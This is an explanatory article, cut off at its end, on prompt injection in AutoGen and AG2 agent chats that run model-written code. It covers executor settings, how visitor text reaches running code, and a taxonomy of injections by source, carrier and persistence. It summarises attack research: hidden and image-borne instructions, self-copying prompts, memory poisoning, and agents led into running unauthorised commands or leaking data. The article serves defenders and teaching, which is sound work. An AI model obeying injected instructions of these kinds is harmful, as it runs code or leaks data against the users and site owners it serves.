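# Prompt injection through user input in agent chats that run code

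## What is an agent-to-agent chat, and how does it come to run code?

Prompt injection is text that makes a language model obey an attacker instead of the people it works for. In an ordinary chatbot, the result is usually a bad answer. But some AI assistants consist of two or more programs that converse with each other, one writing code and another running it. If a stranger writes the first message in that conversation, an injection can run a command on someone else's computer.

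Developers build assistants that run code because tasks such as analysing data, fitting a model or drawing a chart from a file often go better with a calculation than with a guess. A widely used design comes from AutoGen, which Microsoft says began as a research project at Microsoft Research. Its two-agent chat is small enough to follow from first message to last.

### The parts

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text, having learned from an enormous amount of writing what text tends to come next. Microsoft (2026), explaining what its agent software adds, says, "A model on its own can only generate text." If a model writes a command to delete a file, the file remains until another program runs the command.

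The developer of an assistant writes a system prompt, a set of instructions that the user normally never sees. The model receives it before the messages, which are pieces of text labeled with their sender. On each turn, the model receives the system prompt and the conversation so far, and its reply becomes the next message.

An agent is a program that sends and receives messages and acts on them, usually by calling a language model, running code or using tools. A tool is an ordinary function, such as one that looks up the weather, which the agent can run when the model outputs a call to it. An agent framework is a software library for building and connecting agents. AutoGen is one such framework. Its agents don't all need a language model, and the one that runs the code usually doesn't have one. AG2 is a fork of AutoGen, meaning a copy that a separate group now maintains. AG2's older line,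 AG2 Classic, keeps AutoGen's original classes and much of its documentation.

### Four messages to reach 233

AG2's *Code Execution* compares the two-agent chat to a programmer working with a code interpreter. The code writer has a language model but cannot run code, so that job goes to a code executor, which has no language model. Developers could build both from the same general-purpose agent class, but they mostly use two ready-made classes, AssistantAgent for the writer and UserProxyAgent for the executor, which AG2's *Code Executors* presents as a convenient shortcut. The arrangement comes from AutoGen, whose original tutorial, also called *Code Executors*, uses the same two roles.

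The code writer has a system prompt before the chat starts. Under AG2's example prompt, the model must solve tasks with Python or shell code (commands for the operating system), put the code in a labelled block, and supply complete programs, because the code executor cannot edit them. The model should read the result, correct any error and send the whole program again. When everything is done, it should reply with the word TERMINATE. Throughout the prompt, "the user" refers to the code executor.

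A conversation between agents begins with the initiating chat, a call that carries the first message and is named `initiate_chat` in AutoGen. The developer makes the call on the code executor and gives the code writer as the recipient, so the task goes out under the executor's name. In AG2's harmless example, the first message is "Write Python code to calculate the 14th Fibonacci number."

That first message is a fixed sentence in the developer's program, but the framework also accepts a function that composes the message when the program runs. In AG2's *Task Solving with Code Generation, Execution and Debugging*, such a function reads a data file and pastes its contents after a request for a blog post. The model receives whatever the file contains at that moment as part of the task.

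The second message is the code writer's reply, which contains a sentence or two of explanation, a block of Python and a paragraph on how the Python works. The code starts a list with 0 and 1, keeps appending the sum of the last two entries until the list is long enough, and prints the fourteenth entry. At this point the reply is only text, and nothing has been computed.

The executor, which does not use a language model, then searches the message for a code block and ignores the prose around it. It saves the block as a file in a working folder. The model can choose the file's name by putting it in a comment on the block's first line. The executor then starts a new process, a separate running program, to execute the file and reads whatever the process prints.

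The third message, from the executor to the writer, contains the program's printed output, 233, and an exit code of 0. An exit code of 0 conventionally means that a program finished without an error. It doesn't show that the program was the right one to run or that its answer is correct. AG2's example counts 0 as the first Fibonacci number, which makes the fourteenth 233. A program that started the sequence at 1 would print 377 instead, and it would also return an exit code of 0.

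In the fourth message, the code writer gives the 14th Fibonacci number as 233, lists the sequence up to it and ends with TERMINATE. The executor's side checks incoming messages for this signal, and the chat stops when it is found. The check can be very crude. In the *Task Solving* example, it tests whether the message text ends with that word.

If the program had crashed, the third message would have contained the error instead, and the writer would have sent a corrected version. The two agents can repeat this exchange many times. The design is attractive because the model receives its code's output, including any errors, without a person having to relay it.

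In AG2's next example, the task is to plot the year's share-price gains for Tesla and Meta. In the recorded run, from February 2024, the code writer replied with a shell command to install three software packages and a Python script to download the prices and save a chart. The executor ran both in order. So the same loop that added up Fibonacci numbers can, unchanged, also run the package installer and reach the internet.

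In that run, the system prompt told the model to send at most one code block per reply, but the model sent two. This caused no harm, but the executor does not enforce the system prompt's instructions. It runs whatever code it finds in a reply.

### Who is watching, and where the code runs

UserProxyAgent is a program that takes a person's place in the chat. Although "user proxy" suggests a person, or at least someone acting with a person's attention, the program may run on a server with nobody present. Whether anyone can review the code before it runs depends on the `human_input_mode` setting, for which AG2 documents three values.

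With ALWAYS, the agent waits for a person to type something each time it receives a message. With TERMINATE, it waits only when a termination message arrives or when it has reached its limit on automatic replies. With NEVER, it does not wait, and the chat runs until one of those two conditions ends it.

UserProxyAgent uses ALWAYS by default, and AG2 explains that the Fibonacci example uses it so that a person can check the code for safety. Just before the code executes, the log shows "NO HUMAN INPUT RECEIVED", followed by notices that the agent is using its automatic reply and is executing the code block. The person had a chance to step in but typed nothing, and the code ran. Under ALWAYS, an empty answer therefore counts as permission, so a tired or hurried person who keeps pressing the return key approves everything.

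The *Task Solving* example chooses NEVER, which means no human input ever arrives. Code in this example runs automatically whenever a code block arrives without human input, so every code block that arrives runs automatically.

The limit on automatic replies, max_consecutive_auto_reply, is ten in that example. If the developer doesn't set a number, the framework uses a built-in default, and under ALWAYS the limit has no effect. The limit helps prevent two agents from exchanging messages indefinitely and running up a bill. It does very little for safety, since a harmful program needs only one reply to run.

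The developer passes the remaining settings, which control code execution, in code_execution_config. Its value is either False, meaning that this agent never runs code, or a set of options for the working folder, the time limit, and how many recent messages to search for code (only the latest by default). Code execution is on by default for UserProxyAgent.

One of the options, use_docker, sets whether the code runs in Docker, which is software that runs programs inside containers. A container is a kind of sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files and network addresses the code can reach and what permissions it has. AG2 strongly recommends using Docker, and True has been the default since AutoGen changed it in 2024. With False, the code runs in the same environment as the framework and can in practice reach the same files and stored passwords.

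A developer can bypass that default by giving the agent a ready-made local executor, which runs code directly on the machine rather than in Docker. AG2 attaches a danger notice to local execution, warns that running model-written code "poses a security risk to your host environment", and advises against local execution in production. Yet the *Task Solving* example, which a newcomer might well copy, combines the local executor with NEVER. That is a reasonable way to save time for a developer trying out their own questions on a laptop, but the same twenty or so lines could run unchanged behind a public web form, where they would be unsafe.

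### Where the software stands in late 2026

Both frameworks that use initiate_chat are now old software. Microsoft (2025) announced a successor to AutoGen, Microsoft Agent Framework, on 1 October 2025, and promised to keep supporting AutoGen while putting most of its investment into the new framework. Microsoft (2026) released version 1.0 of the new framework on 3 April 2026 and told AutoGen users that it was time to migrate. According to the notice on Microsoft's *AutoGen* code page, the project is in maintenance mode, will get no new features and is managed by the community. It is not entirely clear how much upkeep that includes. In a statement in VentureBeat's *Microsoft retires AutoGen and debuts Agent Framework to unify and govern*, Microsoft had said that bug fixes and security patches would continue.

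AG2 went through the same change a few months later. Version 0.14.0 came out on 26 June 2026, the redesigned version 1.0.0 on 27 July, and version 1.3.4 on 22 November (Wang and Wu, 2026, *ag2 1.3.4*). According to AG2's *Release History*, 0.14 was the last feature release of the original code, which is now called AG2 Classic and gets only critical and security fixes.

AG2 says Classic programs will keep working in maintenance mode, and it advises their owners to stay on Classic because version 1.0 is not a drop-in replacement. So assistants that use a UserProxyAgent will probably be running for years.

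The new frameworks keep the write-and-run pattern but have mostly dropped the second agent. The current edition of AG2's *Code Execution* describes the pattern as "the model writes code, code runs, results come back", which also fits the Fibonacci chat. But the old executor searched messages for code blocks, while an agent in AG2 1.x has a code-running tool that the model calls with the program as input. The code runs either in a sandbox at the company that supplies the model or in an environment that the developer picks. There is no default environment, so forgetting a setting can't cause code to run on the developer's own machine. The Docker option starts without network access.

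Microsoft's framework was slower to add this. As of March 2026, its migration guide offered a code interpreter hosted by the model's provider, but local code execution, which AutoGen had, was still only planned. On 23 April, Microsoft's post *CodeAct in Agent Framework* (2026) introduced an add-on with a tool named execute_code. The model writes a short Python program, and the tool runs it in a fresh micro-VM, a very small virtual computer.

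The pattern was brought back for speed. An agent that calls its tools one at a time has to return to the model after each step, whereas a program can make dozens of calls in one run. On Microsoft's sample task of totalling the orders of eight customers, the program took 13.23 seconds and 2,489 tokens (the units of text that providers charge for), compared with 27.81 seconds and 6,890 tokens for step-by-step calls. These figures come from a single run on a task well suited to the method, and Microsoft advises against using the method for agents that make only one or two calls per turn. But savings of that size give developers a strong motive to let models write programs. The add-on remains optional and was still in beta when Microsoft published *agent-framework-hyperlight 1.0.0b261112* (2026) on 12 November 2026.

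There, human_input_mode also has a successor, an approval setting on each tool that is either always_require or never_require. Under always_require, the program waits until somebody decides, so an unanswered prompt no longer lets the code run. According to Microsoft's *CodeAct*, however, the decision covers the whole block of code, not each action inside it. Microsoft's short introductory sample for the tool uses never_require.

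## How can a user's text end up as running code?

The developer wrote the first message in the Fibonacci chat, but on a website a visitor often writes it. AG2's tutorial *Streaming input and output using WebSockets* (2025) shows how to build a weather chatbot that passes whatever a visitor types into a text box, unchanged, to `initiate_chat` as the first message. The chatbot is a mock-up that reports sunny weather for every city, but AG2 recommends the same architecture for customer support and virtual assistants.

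A data-analysis site could work the same way. A visitor uploads a spreadsheet and asks a question about it, a code writer produces a program to answer it, and a code executor runs the program on the owner's server. Suppose one visitor instead asks for a Python program that prints "pineapple". If the server runs it, the program does no harm, but the visitor has chosen what runs on the owner's server, and another visitor may choose a harmful program.

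### From the text box to the executor

In step 1, the visitor types into a text box and the page sends the text to the server. The weather chatbot has no login and no length limit. A commercial site would probably have both, but neither checks what the text asks for, so the pineapple request would still pass.

In step 2, the application places the text in the first message. According to AG2's *Initiate Chat*, the framework composes the message, adds it to the history and asks the recipient for a reply. Developers can insert functions that inspect or change the message at points called hooks. AG2's *UserProxyAgent* shows that every hook is empty by default, including five with "safeguard" in their names, and so are the lists of input and output guardrails. The framework raises an error if a message has neither content nor a function call, but by default it doesn't check what the message asks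 for.

In step 3, the model receives the text together with the developer's system prompt. A common mistake is to paste user input into the system prompt itself, where it looks like the developer's own words. GitHub's *System prompt injection*, the documentation for an automated code check, advises developers to put user input in a message with the "user" role instead. That is good advice, but an initiating chat already follows it, and the pineapple request is still a request for a program when it arrives in a user message.

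The model's response to the request depends on its training and the system prompt. AG2's example prompt for a code writer suggests code for tasks such as browsing the web, reading a file or checking the operating system, and it doesn't limit the model to data analysis. Under that prompt, the visitor doesn't need a trick, because the model would be following the developer's instructions. If the owner added a line telling the model to refuse everything except data analysis, it might refuse the request. A visitor who still got the program would have carried out a prompt injection in the full sense.

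In step 4, the model replies, probably with a friendly sentence and a one-line code block. The framework checks the reply for the signal that ends the chat. It doesn't check whether the code fits the purpose of the site, because it has no information about that purpose.

In step 5, the executor extracts the code block and runs it. If a person is supposed to approve the code, they do so at this step. The executor may also check the code itself. Microsoft documents a local executor for AutoGen that compares command-line code with a list of dangerous commands before running it. A list like that can stop some well-known destructive commands, but it doesn't include "pineapple" and doesn't check whether the owner wanted the program.

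### The settings that let it through

For the pineapple program to run, the owner must have left code execution on, as a data-analysis site has to, and changed `human_input_mode` from ALWAYS to NEVER, as AG2's weather tutorial does. Keeping ALWAYS might not have helped much, because AG2's websocket connection carries the agents' requests for input as well as their output. The request for approval would therefore go to the same visitor who asked for the pineapple.

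With the default Docker setting, the program would print its word inside a container. According to AG2's *Code execution is now by default inside docker container* (2024), the developer gets an error if Docker isn't running, and can then start it, switch code execution off, or let the code run locally. Setting the environment variable AUTOGEN_USE_DOCKER to False switches every agent to local execution, which is probably tempting for a developer who is short on time.

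Code execution can also be on by accident. The weather tutorial never mentions `code_execution_config`, so the default applies, and a chatbot that only needs to look up the weather also gets a working code executor. AG2's *Websockets*, a notebook with nearly the same chatbot, sets `code_execution_config` to False. The model there could still write the pineapple program, but the visitor would only see it as text. Any site that doesn't need to run code can use this setting to close the route completely.

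### When the text reaches the executor first

So far, the visitor's text has gone to the code writer, so a model has processed it before anything reached the executor. Whether that happens depends on how the developer connected the agents.

An agent in AG2 Classic tries its possible replies in a fixed order. It checks for termination and human input, handles tool calls, runs code blocks, and then asks a language model for a reply. The code writer has code execution turned off, so it skips that step and goes on to the model. An agent with code execution turned on will run a code block from any message passed to it, whether or not a model wrote it. In AG2's example, the developer writes a message by hand with a few lines of Python that draw a scatter plot, and the executor runs them.

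AutoGen's newer CodeExecutorAgent can do the same. In an example from Microsoft's *Source code for autogen_agentchat.agents._code_executor_agent*, an agent with no model receives a message labelled as coming from "user" and runs the line of code in it, which prints "Hello world". The `sources` setting limits the agent to code from senders the developer names. Without this setting, the agent checks every message it receives for code, and in a group chat these can include the user's.

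If a stranger's text can reach such an agent directly, the stranger doesn't need prompt injection, because there is no model that might refuse to run the code. A careful system prompt makes no difference either. The developer can prevent this by naming the code writer as the only source of code the agent will run. In the newer designs with a code-running tool, such as Microsoft's, a code block typed by a user is only text until a model acts on it.

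### Why the model can't separate instructions from data

In the usual arrangement, then, a lot depends on the model. It would help if the model could treat the system prompt as instructions and everything else as material to work on, but current models can't do this reliably because of the form of their input.

A developer sees a list of messages, each with a role such as system, user or tool. Before the model receives them, software joins them into one long sequence of tokens, with special tokens to mark where each role begins and ends. The model computes the next token from the whole sequence, so any part can affect the result. During training, the model learns to give more weight to some roles than to others. But this is only a tendency, and no separate mechanism stops a sentence in a user's message or a web page from acting as an instruction.

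Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, measured how weak the markers can be. They wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in the markers of five different roles, then trained a small classifier to tell from the model's internal activity which role's markers were around a passage. Since the passages were identical, the classifier could only learn the effect of the markers. They then applied it to a conversation about gardening, using OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b. With the correct markers, the passages of the model's own reasoning scored an average of 85% as reasoning. With no markers, they scored 83%. When the researchers wrapped the entire conversation in user markers, those passages still scored 85% as reasoning and only 2% as user text, so the style of the writing had outweighed the markers.

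This seems to matter for attacks as well. Ye and colleagues tried 1,000 times to make an agent send out private data. The attempts succeeded 2% of the time where the classifier measured the least confusion about roles and 70% of the time where it measured the most.

Even when nobody is attacking them, models break the convention that the system message outranks the user's. In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) gave 14 open-weight models harmless instructions that contradicted each other, such as different ways to capitalise a field name, and scored almost 1.9 million replies. When the operator's instruction came first, in the system message, every Qwen model they tested followed later instructions instead in most conflicts. The two gpt-oss models mostly followed the operator when they acted. In tasks that involved calling a tool or writing a file, all 14 models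 followed the operator's instruction less often in its official role than when the same text came first as a labelled user message, by 6 to 49 percentage points.

Laddha and colleagues tested no closed models, and they used conflicting instructions about capital letters rather than attacks, so these numbers are not attack success rates. But the ranking differs between model families, as one would expect if the models learned it. If software enforced the ranking, it would hold for every model. Of the replies that followed one of two conflicting instructions, at most about 3% mentioned the conflict or hedged.

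### The comparison with SQL injection

Web developers have dealt with a similar problem, SQL injection, for nearly 30 years. SQL is a language for querying databases. If a program builds a query by pasting in whatever a customer types as their name, someone can type a piece of SQL instead and change what the query does.

Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection. The program sends the database a query with a blank for the customer's name, and sends the name separately. The database determines what the query does from the query alone and treats the name only as a value. If a visitor types SQL into the name field, the database searches for a customer whose name is that text.

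In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that there is a good chance prompt injection will never be fixed in the way that parameterised queries fixed SQL injection. A database processes instructions separately from data, so it can enforce the separation, but a language model only predicts the next token. Developers can train a model to favour instructions or mark some text as data, but the underlying technology doesn't distinguish between the two. David C therefore considers the comparison with SQL injection dangerous, because it encourages people to hope for a similar fix.

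The closest equivalent to the SQL remedy is a setting that stops typed text from turning into the special role markers. But Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026) found in *Same Bytes, Different Authority* that it misses the markers around tool output in 33 of 67 tokenizer configurations, which cover 255 of the 400 most-downloaded open chat models. Even a complete version would protect only the markers, so typed text could still be worded as an instruction.

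Researchers are working on stronger ways to separate instructions from data. Possible approaches listed in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) include typed regions of the prompt and blocks of data that cannot act as instructions. For now, delimiters, role labels and written warnings are useful but "do not create a hard security boundary", according to the survey.

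The data-analysis site has a further problem that better models wouldn't solve. The visitor's question has to instruct the code writer, whereas a customer's name never needs to instruct the database. Even a perfect separation of instructions from data would therefore class the pineapple request as an instruction, like "plot my sales by month". The owner would still have to decide which instructions to permit. The separation would help with the contents of the spreadsheet, which the model should analyse but never treat as instructions.

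### Whose computer is at risk?

When a developer tries out an assistant on their own laptop, prompt injection through user input is at most the user attacking themselves, because the text, the computer and the files all belong to the same person. Someone who persuades the assistant to print "pineapple" gains nothing, since they could have run the same line in Python themselves. The model may still put the developer's files at risk by writing a bad program by mistake.

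On a hosted service, the user is a stranger, and the program runs on a server that the owner owns or rents. The data it can reach may belong to the owner or to other customers. In the weather tutorial, for example, the developer keeps the key to a paid OpenAI account in a file on the server. The visitor risks none of this. Security researchers call a trusted program a confused deputy when someone tricks it into using its permissions for a person who lacks them, and a public site with a code executor fits this description well. The owner can reduce the risk by giving each visitor a separate, empty, disposable machine. A visitor who wrecks that machine probably does little harm to anyone else, though the owner still pays for it.

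An honest user can also bring in a stranger's words. They might paste an email into the text box, upload a spreadsheet that someone else made, or give the assistant a link. For a link, the code writer writes a program to download the page, the executor prints the page's contents, and the text enters the conversation in the executor's reply. From there it can influence the next program. An attacker who has never visited the site can therefore put the honest user at risk, because the assistant can reach that user's files and account. If the assistant runs on the user's laptop, the laptop is at risk too, and if it runs on a hosted service, so is the owner's server.

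Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of case in *Your AI, My Shell*, using two AI code editors, GitHub Copilot and Cursor. They hid instructions in files of coding rules, which developers often download and add to their projects. When a developer asked only for help with a coding task, the hidden instructions could make the editor run unauthorised commands on the developer's computer. The attack success rate was between 41% and 84%, depending on the editor and the model. The researchers had switched on automatic execution, which they say developers frequently do, and the models date from 2025, so the rates may be quite different today.

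Users generally know which part of a message they pasted, but the model usually receives the whole message as one block. Panthi, Yeamin and Abdelfattah (2026), in *Can LLMs Separate Pasted Artifacts from User Speech?*, tested whether 20 models could tell where the pasted text ended without help. They took 300 pieces of text for editing and added a casual remark from the user on the line below, such as "I barely slept last night". Depending on the model, the remark ended up in the edited text in 7.7% to 66.7% of cases. An extra blank line didn't help, but markers around the pasted text cut the rate from 19% to 2% for Claude Opus 4.8 and from 32% to 11.7% for GPT-5.6-sol.

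That experiment had no attacker, and a stray remark in an email is only a small embarrassment, but the models confused two sources that a person could easily have told apart. Some products have begun to tell the model where text came from. Since September 2026, the VS Code chat box of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, has marked pastes of more than 800 characters or two line breaks so that the model can distinguish them from typed text. Panthi and colleagues calculate that a length threshold like this would leave 100 of their 300 examples unmarked.

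## What kinds of prompt injection are known?

A visitor can type a request for a pineapple program into the data-analysis site, or a stranger can hide the same request in a spreadsheet that the visitor uploads. The same model receives both, but the site's owner has to guard against them in different places. So it helps to sort injections by where the text comes from, what carries it and how long it stays active.

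Another way to sort prompt injections is by their wording. PIAtlas, the scheme in *SoK* (2026), classifies techniques such as encoding a request, splitting it up or surrounding it with forged context, but doesn't cover the delivery channel or the attacker's goal. However, an attacker can reword a request at any time, while the routes into an application change only when its developer changes them.

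### Where the text comes from

Direct prompt injection comes from the person using the application. On the data-analysis site, a visitor might tell the assistant to forget about charts and write a poem about pineapples.

This kind gave the problem its name. In September 2022, Riley Goodside showed on Twitter that GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model, would abandon a translation and print a silly phrase if the text to be translated contained instructions to do so. This worked even when the prompt included a warning about such tricks. The next day, the programmer Willison proposed the term "prompt injection", by analogy with SQL injection, in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (2022). Willison hoped for a model with separate inputs for instructions and data, but added a note in April 2023 that this looked extremely difficult, if not impossible.

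In November 2022, Perez and Ribeiro's *Ignore Previous Prompt* measured prompt injection using 35 prompts from OpenAI's examples page. It distinguished goal hijacking, which makes the model print text the attacker chose, from prompt leaking, which makes it reveal the developer's instructions. Short handwritten attacks hijacked the goal in up to 58.6% of attempts when the chosen text was hostile and 70% when it was harmless. Prompt leaking succeeded in up to 23.6% of attempts. Goal hijacking worked only 13.8% of the time on the weakest model tested, perhaps because that model was worse at following instructions in general.

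An indirect prompt injection is an instruction hidden in content that the assistant reads. For example, a cell in a supplier's spreadsheet might contain an instruction to mention pineapples in every summary. An honest visitor who uploads the spreadsheet then gets a sales summary that mentions pineapples.

In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) studied attacks by someone other than the person typing. Earlier research had mostly assumed that the person typing was the attacker. The paper demonstrates attacks on Microsoft's Bing Chat, code-completion tools and the researchers' own test applications. It describes planting text in web pages that a search might retrieve, in code repositories and in emails. It also describes "user-driven" injection, in which someone copies text from an attacker's website and pastes it into a chat.

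Indirect injection can happen by accident. In *Prompt injection*, a collection of blog posts, Willison (2025) describes a developer who gave a chatbot software documentation and asked it for the meaning of life. The chatbot answered as a witty gerbil because its search had retrieved a passage from the release notes with an example prompt that asked a model to be a witty gerbil.

An injection can also come from another agent. An agent that reads web pages might end its report with a request to mention pineapples, and the code writer might comply. Although the reading agent usually picked up the request from a page, this route deserves its own class because filters on the text box or upload form don't check messages between agents. The two-agent chat also has this route, through the executor's replies.

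Paul and Nandy (2026) compared these sources in *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, using a system of six agents that analysed financial documents. They tried 50 texts on each of 14 routes and counted how often an agent acted outside its permitted role. Injections succeeded 19% of the time when typed by the user, 43% when placed in tool results, including retrieved documents, and 31% when placed in messages from other agents. Attacks on the orchestrator, which decides which agent acts next, succeeded 28% of the time. Some of these were control-flow hijacking, which changes which agents are called rather than only what one of them writes.

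For each route, Paul and Nandy reported the worst result among three models, all from 2024, so current models may do much better. The ranking of the routes is probably more useful than the rates. The system prompts in the test gave some protection against users, but the agents had to read documents to do their work, and an instruction was harder to recognise in a document.

### Injections that copy themselves

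Greshake and colleagues had warned that an injected email could make an assistant send the same text to other people, as a computer worm does. Lee and Tiwari (2024), in *Prompt Infection*, tried the idea inside a single application. They built chains of agents. The first agent read an email, PDF or web page, and the others, such as a summariser and an editor, worked on the result. The document contained a task for the agents and a request to repeat the whole text in the reply, so if the first agent complied, the next one received the text too. For comparison, the researchers used a version that asked agents only to pass on the task, without the request to repeat the whole text.

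When every agent could read the full conversation, the self-copying version did better than the non-copying version at tasks such as spreading a scam. Its success rate was 13.92% higher with GPT-4o and about three times as high with GPT-3.5 Turbo. When agents could read only part of the conversation, the self-copying version succeeded about 20% less often, but the non-copying version struggled to get past the second agent. For data theft in longer chains with a shared conversation, though, the non-copying version did somewhat better, probably because reproducing a long text added to the agents' work.

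GPT-3.5 Turbo resisted more of these attacks than the stronger GPT-4o because it often garbled the injected text or failed to act on it, not because it recognised the attacks. It seldom ignored the injected text. Lee and Tiwari also tried labelling each message with the name of the agent that sent it, which reduced the success rate by only 5%. Combining these labels with a special symbol to mark agents' text stopped every attack they tried, but the attacks were handwritten, and a more persistent attacker might have succeeded.

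Paul and Nandy's later figure of 31% is for injections passed from one agent to another. It supports the finding that agents accept instructions from each other, but it doesn't measure how far a self-copying text would spread. Such a text wouldn't spread in AutoGen's two-agent chat, because the executor has no language model to influence, but it could in a group chat with several models.

### What can carry the text

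The simplest way to deliver a prompt injection is in visible text. Anyone looking at the text box could read the request for a pineapple poem, for example.

Instructions can be hidden in text that the model reads but that a person checking the document on a screen won't see. For example, a web page might ask for pineapples in white letters on a white background. Greshake and colleagues found that Bing Chat, running in a sidebar of Microsoft's browser, could be influenced by instructions on the open page that the user couldn't see. *Hijacking multi-agent systems in your PajaMAS*, from the security company Trail of Bits, lists other hiding places, including invisible characters, image descriptions and comments in a page's source code.

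Images can carry instructions to any model that reads pictures. For example, a photograph of a fruit bowl could include the instruction "answer in rhyme" in faint lettering. Willison describes a demonstration in which the team behind the Brave browser put instructions in an image, in text too faint for people to see. The assistant in a rival browser, Perplexity's Comet, followed the instructions when given a screenshot.

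The audio equivalent would be a voice memo in which the speaker asks for a rhyming summary. Willison's evidence is an accidental failure. An OpenAI employee acknowledged that an earlier audio model, when told to read out the question "What is the capital of Italy", would often say "Rome". The model had treated its script as a request. Willison suspects that speech transcription models could make the same mistake.

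Links are text, so a model can read an instruction in a web address, such as a request for a pineapple fact at the end, without opening the page. Trail of Bits built a demonstration that put an instruction after the # sign in an address, where the text normally points to a place on the page. The system's security check covered only content from the web, so it didn't cover the address, which came from the user.

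Tool descriptions state what each tool does and when the model should call it. A weather tool's description could also include an instruction to end every forecast with a pineapple fact. Users may never read these descriptions, and a supplier can change one after the user has approved the tool, so Willison recommends that applications display them and warn about changes. In *Red-Teaming Coding Agents from a Tool-Invocation Perspective*, Xie, Luo and colleagues (2025) used tool descriptions and tool results to get all six coding assistants they tested, including Cursor and Claude Code, to execute their commands.

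### How long it stays active

An injection may affect a single reply, as when a visitor asks for the next chart title to rhyme. But text in the first message stays in the conversation and can still influence the fifth or tenth program the agent writes. Ending the chat normally removes the injection.

If the assistant has a memory that outlasts the chat, an injection can be stored there and affect later chats. Suppose an uploaded file makes the assistant save a preference for yellow charts. The assistant will then make yellow charts in next week's chat, even though the user doesn't ask for them there.

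Greshake and colleagues had already described this possibility in 2023. In the Trail of Bits demonstration, one web page made an agent save a false user preference about what to do with code it found online. When the user later asked for a page about birds, the agent passed the code on that page to another agent, which ran it. Someone investigating the second request would have to check the agent's memory to find the cause.

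An injection stored in an agent's memory works only if the agent retrieves it. Lee and Tiwari simulated a small town of agents that talked in pairs and recalled the three memories with the highest combined score for importance, relevance and recency. GPT-4o rated the importance of the injected text at 1.94 out of 10, and the text soon stopped spreading. When the text also influenced its own importance rating, the rating rose to 10, and the text reached every agent in a town of ten in an average of 4.7 turns.

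### Jailbreaking, and users who are attackers

People often use "jailbreaking" to mean prompt injection, but Willison distinguished them by their targets in a March 2024 post. Jailbreaking targets the model's built-in safety measures, to make it produce something it should refuse to produce for anyone. Prompt injection targets an application that combines untrusted text with its developer's instructions.

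The pineapple poem is therefore an injection but not a jailbreak, because an ordinary chatbot would have no reason to refuse it. Using a role-playing story to get abusive text from a model that has no developer instructions is only a jailbreak.

When the user is the attacker, one message can both depart from the developer's task and ask for something the model should refuse to write for a stranger anywhere. For example, a visitor might ask the data-analysis site for a program that would damage the server. If the model writes it, the model has failed both to stay on task and to refuse a harmful request, and it is hard to say which failure mattered. Willison points out that the two protections also overlap because many chat products put some of their safety rules in the system prompt, so a user who overrides the prompt gets rid of those rules as well.

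The difference is clearer when the attacker is a third party, because the request may be ordinary. Forwarding the latest sales figures is a normal job for an email assistant when its owner asks, but it leaks data if the instruction comes from a stranger's email. Willison warns that a filter trained on jailbreaks might block a request for a dangerous recipe but allow the request for sales figures.

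Training a code-writing model to refuse harmful requests has the same limit, because a program that lists files can be routine on one computer and harmful on another.

Pillar Security's *The terminology problem causing security teams real risks* reports that OWASP's 2025 list and MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, both class jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection. Grouping them is reasonable for a public site with a code executor, which has to stop both. But an owner who buys "prompt injection protection" should ask which of the two the vendor tested against.

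### How the standard lists sort them

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) is a non-profit foundation that publishes ranked lists of security risks. Its current list for language-model applications, released on 3 August 2026, ranks prompt injection first (OWASP, 2026). According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), that entry now includes cross-modal attacks, which use carriers such as images, and injections that persist in memory.

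Prompt injection's top ranking reflects what security specialists worry about more than how often attacks happen. Cyber Security News reports that practitioners' votes counted for about 75% of the ranking and data from 7,714 incidents for about 25%. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that prompt injection came first for the third year running despite relatively few recorded incidents.

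Two other entries matter for assistants that run code. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* lists excessive agency third and improper output handling tenth. Excessive agency means that a system has more functions, permissions or autonomy than it should. Improper output handling means that a program uses a model's output without adequate checks, as when an executor runs every code block it finds. Improper output handling was fifth in the 2025 list. The list covers all kinds of applications, including many that never run the model's output, so the lower rank shouldn't reassure the owner of a code executor.

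OWASP has a separate list for agents with narrower categories, which Cycode's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* dates to 9 December 2025. Agent goal hijack (ASI01) covers malicious content that changes what an agent is trying to do. The list also includes memory and context poisoning (ASI06) and insecure communication between agents (ASI07).

TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* summarizes ASI05, unexpected code execution, as covering agents that "generate or execute unsafe code or commands without proper isolation or review". An incident can fit this entry without prompt injection, such as when a visitor gets a harmful program from a site whose system prompt didn't forbid it. The Trail of Bits demonstration with the bird page would fit ASI01, ASI05 and ASI06 at once.

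The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a catalogue of software flaws, includes CWE-1427, "Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting". This entry applies when a product builds a prompt from outside data and the model can't distinguish that data from the developer's instructions. It covers both direct and indirect injection, regardless of what carries the injection. GitHub's code check for system prompt injection is narrower and looks for user input placed in the system prompt.

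### Which kinds can enter through the initiating chat?

The table assumes an application like the data-analysis site, which passes a visitor's input to the code writer as the first message.

| Kind | Can it enter in the first message? | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | Yes | The visitor types it. |
| Indirect | Yes | The visitor pastes it, or the application copies a file into the message. Otherwise it can arrive later, in the executor's output. |
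| From another agent | Sometimes | Another agent has to write the first message. Otherwise it arrives later. |
| Self-copying | Yes | It can spread only if the application has a second agent with a language model. |
| Visible text | Yes | None. |
| Hidden text | Yes | Pasted text or file contents include characters that the visitor can't see. |
| Image | Sometimes | The application accepts images and the model can read them. |
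| Audio | Sometimes | The application accepts speech, directly or as a transcript. |
| Link | Yes | The address is part of the message. The page behind it arrives only if a program or tool opens it. |
| Tool description | No | The model receives it with the list of tools, separately from the visitor's message. |
| Active in one chat | Yes | It can affect any reply until the chat ends. |
| Stored in memory | Yes | The assistant can save text that outlasts the chat. In later chats the text comes from memory, so the first message may look harmless. |

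## What can go wrong when an injected assistant can run code?

A bad answer from an injected chatbot usually does harm only if somebody believes it or acts on it. On the data-analysis site, the code executor immediately runs the code in the reply, so the damage depends on what that code can do on the computer where it runs.

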